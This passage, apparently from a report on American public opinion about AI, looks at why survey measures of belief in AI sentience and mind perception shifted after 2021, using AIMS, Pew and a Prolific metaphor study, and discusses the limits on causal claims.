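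Only 25% of Prolific members were not sure whether existing AI is sentient, 13 points fewer than on the panels, and more of them said no. If their greater experience explains some of this difference, familiarity may resolve people's doubts mainly by convincing them that current AI feels nothing. Growing use of chatbots would then reduce belief in sentient AI over time but have little effect on moral views about a machine that *could* feel.

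The "No opinion" answers to the agree–disagree statements could provide a further test, because attention might be expected to move answers most where the fewest people had formed a view. In 2021, "No opinion" answers averaged 18% on the policy and activism statements, 14% on whether AI should be subservient to humans and 11% on perceived threat. Yet perceived threat rose, while support for policies to protect AI did not. That counts against the idea that attention alone pushed unformed opinions upwards, although news coverage also dealt far more with danger than with protecting machines.

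### What people picture when they read "AI"

Answers can also change without new beliefs or a surge in attention if people picture a different example of AI. Someone who has always thought fluent chatbots were smarter than robots would give a higher rating when picturing ChatGPT than when picturing a factory robot.

AIMS kept the same definition of "robots/AIs" throughout, which probably limited changes in what respondents pictured but did not prevent them. Anthis and colleagues avoided naming products so that the questions would still make sense years later. They regard differences in how people interpret the terms as part of the public opinion they want to measure. That is reasonable for describing opinion, but it makes it harder to explain why an average changed.

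Pew Research Center first asked people directly what they picture when they think of AI in February 2026. In Pew's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), 29% of adults named chatbots as the first technology that came to mind, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 6% named generative AI or language models. There is no earlier figure for comparison, though hardly anyone in 2021 could have pictured a chatbot like ChatGPT.

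Picturing chatbots is a poor explanation for the rise in mind perception, because people rated language models lower than AI in general. Anthis and colleagues give these averages for 2023:

| Capacity | Robots/AIs, Main 2023 | Language models, Supplement 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 67.1 | 57.7 |
| Being rational | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Experiencing emotions | 36.8 | 32.7 |
| Having feelings | 36.5 | 31.9 |
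| Average of the four | 48.6 | 42.6 |

If more people had answered the general question with chatbots in mind, the average should have fallen, and it did fall by three points between spring 2023 and late 2024. For this switch to explain the whole fall, half the public would have had to start picturing language models after spring 2023. Pew's 2026 figures for chatbots and language models add up to only 35%, which would produce a fall of about two points, and some of those people must already have been picturing chatbots in 2023. The switch could therefore explain part of the fall, but probably less than half. The six-point difference may also be too large, because the Supplement's questions appeared among others about risk.

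Ratings of concern for named kinds of AI are less vulnerable to this problem because people are told which kind to consider, although "complex language algorithms" is an exception.

### Metaphors for AI

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied what people think AI is like by asking 12,933 US participants, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" Participants answered in their own words. The researchers recruited them through Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 a month, with no data for July 2023 or for May to July 2024. They disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's. After filtering, 11,790 answers remained.

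They analysed the answers in three ways:

- **Themes.** Software converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and grouped similar answers. The researchers then merged these groups by hand into 20 common metaphors.
- **Human-likeness.** A language model judged whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is a more probable sentence than "it is a teacher".
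- **Warmth and competence.** The researchers compared the meaning of each answer with word lists for warm and cold, and for competent and incompetent. Each answer received a score between −1 and 1 on both scales.

The most common metaphors for AI were tool and brain (10% each), followed by search engine (9%). Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, friend, assistant, child, robot or god, and less likely to compare it to a computer, search engine, mirror or synthesizer (something that combines existing material).

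| Score | Relative change | Correlation with time, across 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | +34% | 0.80 |
| Warmth | +41% | 0.62 |
| Competence | −8% | −0.60 |

The percentages are relative changes. If 20% of metaphors were human-like initially, a 34% increase would bring the share to about 27%. A 41% increase in warmth could be a move from about 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. The correlations show that the monthly averages moved fairly steadily in one direction, but they don't show that individuals changed much.

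These results are the best evidence that Americans' ideas about AI kept changing after spring 2023. Hearing more about AI would not by itself give people any particular reason to replace the metaphor "computer" with "teacher". But the new metaphors may be weak evidence of whether people think AI feels anything. For example, two participants gave human-like answers that did not credit AI with sentience. One compared AI to a genius friend with little emotional capacity, and the other compared it to a robot that thinks without feelings.

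Age differences also suggest that human-like language about AI and belief in its sentience are different things, so a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in the other. Cheng and colleagues found that participants over 37 used more human-like metaphors for AI than younger participants did, but in AIMS, people aged 55 and over were less than half as likely as young adults to say that sentient AI exists.

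Some of the change could also come from AI-written answers. Participants could still type out a chatbot's suggestion, and a chatbot may well describe itself as a helpful assistant or a patient teacher. If more participants did this over the sixteen months and the filter caught only the closest matches, human-likeness and warmth would both have risen even if participants' views had not changed.

The fall in perceived competence may help explain why mind perception in AIMS dropped over almost the same period. People who were coming to see AI as friendlier but less competent could have rated it lower on thinking and rationality alone, so it is somewhat more plausible that only those ratings fell. The fall in competence can't confirm this, because the metaphor scores don't convert into points on a slider and the participants came from Prolific.

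The study began about five months after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show what the release changed. Perhaps metaphors had been growing more human-like since long before 2022, or had grown colder during the alarm of early 2023 and were recovering. Cheng and colleagues rule out causal conclusions because each month's answers came from different people at a single point in time.

### Limits on causal claims

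No AIMS wave took place between the LaMDA affair, ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause, so its data can't show how much each contributed to the change. Cheng and colleagues' monthly data collection could have separated the events if it had started in 2021. Pew's December 2022 survey is useful here only for general worry about AI, which had not yet risen. There is no comparable measurement of mind perception or moral concern between the events.

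Because each survey used a new sample, the results also cannot show how many people changed their minds. The 0.7-point rise in belief that sentient AI already exists could mean that 0.7% of the public adopted the belief and nobody dropped it. It could also mean that everyone who held the belief in 2021 dropped it and a different group adopted it, so that almost 37% of the public changed their answer. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they can conclude little about causality from their data.

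An experiment could avoid these problems. Anthis and colleagues describe one that Lima and colleagues published in 2020, before the AIMS series began. The researchers asked 1,270 users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 164 people from another survey platform about 11 possible rights for AI. Participants opposed most of the rights, such as freedom of speech, but supported protection from cruel treatment. Each then received one of four kinds of information meant to correct misconceptions. Support for AI rights rose significantly, and rose most among people who learned that some nonhumans already have legal rights and duties.

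Information can therefore change support for AI rights, so news coverage could too. But the researchers chose their material to answer objections to AI rights, while much of the 2023 coverage was about danger and disruption. The 2025 experiments with the imaginary assistant Corion also used random assignment, but they varied what an AI was like, not how much people had heard about AI.

A direct test would randomly assign some people to receive several AI news stories a week and others to receive stories on another subject. Both groups would answer the AIMS questions before the stories began, immediately after they ended and again some months later. Whether the effect was still present at the final interview would help distinguish a lasting change in belief from temporary attention. With one interview per person, the test would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of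 detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the rise in concern for named kinds of AI. Adjusting for each person's first answers would reduce that to about 800 if answers to the same questions correlate at 0.7 between interviews.
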